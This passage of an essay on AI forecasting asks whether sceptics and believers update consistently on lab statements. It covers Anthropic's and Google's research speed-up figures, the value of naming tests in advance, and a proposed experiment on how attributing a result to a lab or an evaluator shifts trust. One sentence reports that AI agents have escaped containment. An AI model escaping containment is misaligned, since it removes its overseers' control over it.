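Sceptics may have good reason to trust some of a company's statements more than others. In early 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, then tried to calm the excitement two weeks later. Marcus reasonably distrusted the first statement and welcomed the second, because OpenAI had more to gain from the excitement than from ending it. A fair test of a sceptic's consistency should therefore compare statements that serve the company's interests to a similar degree. Google published its internal figures in a safety report, where it was convenient to show modest abilities, so a consistent sceptic should allow for some understatement there.

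The same test applies to believers. Anyone who shortened their timelines on hearing that AI had accelerated Anthropic's research should have lengthened them a little on reading Google's finding of no significant acceleration, unless they already expected it. Tadepalli calls people's reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". He also points out that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals' public models without showing the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, which counts against the view that AI assistance now determines which lab leads.

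According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a considerable speed-up in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers who automatically discount a lab's figures as hype would therefore have corrected this one in the wrong direction. The public statement also left out much of Anthropic's uncertainty, which those who praise the company for candour should admit.

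A second test is whether people said beforehand what would change their minds. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have named certain warning signs, such as AI agents escaping containment or solving Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened. He changed his view in response and accuses others of a "neverending shell game", in which they deny ever having doubted the latest achievement and name another one instead.

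Moving to a new test can be honest, because a test can turn out to measure less than people thought. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do the work of his video editor. A doubter who had named those problems as a test can fairly say that they measured a narrower ability than expected, but should explain why and still change the forecast somewhat. Denying that the achievement was ever surprising is much harder to defend.

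Marcus does well on this test. He offered Musk bets, and at the end of 2024 he set out ten challenges with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. By Marcus's count in September 2026, AI had met none or almost none of them, though an independent count would be more convincing. Some believers have been vaguer. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, although its publishers grade their own predictions every year.

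A dated forecast also commits the forecaster to changing their mind if the date passes without the predicted event. Suppose someone gives the full automation of AI research a 52 per cent chance in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 23 per cent later or never. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, these figures imply a 31 per cent chance for 2028 and 21 per cent for 2029, so the median moves from 2027 to 2029. The forecaster should probably move it further, because the miss also suggests that the reasoning behind the original figures was too optimistic. Someone who instead keeps saying "next year" makes the same mistake as Aaronson's colleagues, but in the other direction.

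### An experiment that changes only the name

Researchers could measure the effect of distrust directly by showing forecasters the same result attributed to different sources. Participants would first estimate how likely it is that a certain capability exists and how likely AGI is by 2030. They would also say how likely AGI would be by 2030 if they knew that the capability existed, and if they knew that it didn't. Everyone would then read a short account of a test, with the same score and description of the method. The account would name a randomly assigned source for the result, which would be the lab that built the model, an outside evaluator or no one.

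The researchers could truthfully attribute the same score to either a developer or an independent tester if both had reported it. Qwen 3, for example, scored 71 per cent on GPQA Diamond, to the nearest point, in both its developer's report and Epoch AI's test. The researchers would need newer and less familiar results, since experts may recognise a famous one. The group that sees no name would show how much the result persuades people when they don't know who reported it, a comparison that Collins and colleagues' experiments lacked.

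Afterwards, participants would say separately whether they thought the score was accurate, whether the capability was real and when AGI would arrive. If distrust leads people to discount the result, those who see the lab's name will become more confident that the capability is real, but by less than those who see the evaluator's name. If distrust causes reversal, some who see the lab's name will become less confident than they were before reading anything. If people disagree mostly about what the capability implies for AGI, the name will make little difference, and people who accept that the capability is real will still draw very different conclusions about AGI.

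The experiment should include disappointing results as well as impressive ones. Believers and sceptics may both reasonably trust a lab's good news less than its bad news, but if their reasoning were motivated, sceptics would attack the impressive results and believers would attack the disappointing ones. Asking everyone to rate the lab's reliability beforehand would help to separate motivated reasoning from an honest difference in trust.

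The effect on timelines would be hard to detect because a single result should move an AGI forecast only slightly. If the lab's name made an average difference of three points and individual changes had a standard deviation of ten, researchers would need about 175 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of finding it. With a panel the size of LEAP's 277 experts, split into two groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more. The capability question would need only 63 people in each group if the difference were ten points and the standard deviation were 20.

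A minority who reverse would be harder to detect, because their answers could be hidden in the average and because people who answer the same question twice rarely give the same number. Another randomly chosen group should therefore answer both sets of questions without reading any result in between. If 20 per cent of that group lowered their estimates, and 22 per cent of those who saw the lab's name did, there would be little sign of reversal. If 40 per cent of those who saw the lab's name lowered theirs, and few of those who saw the evaluator's name did, distrust of labs would be leading a substantial part of the audience to treat good news as bad.
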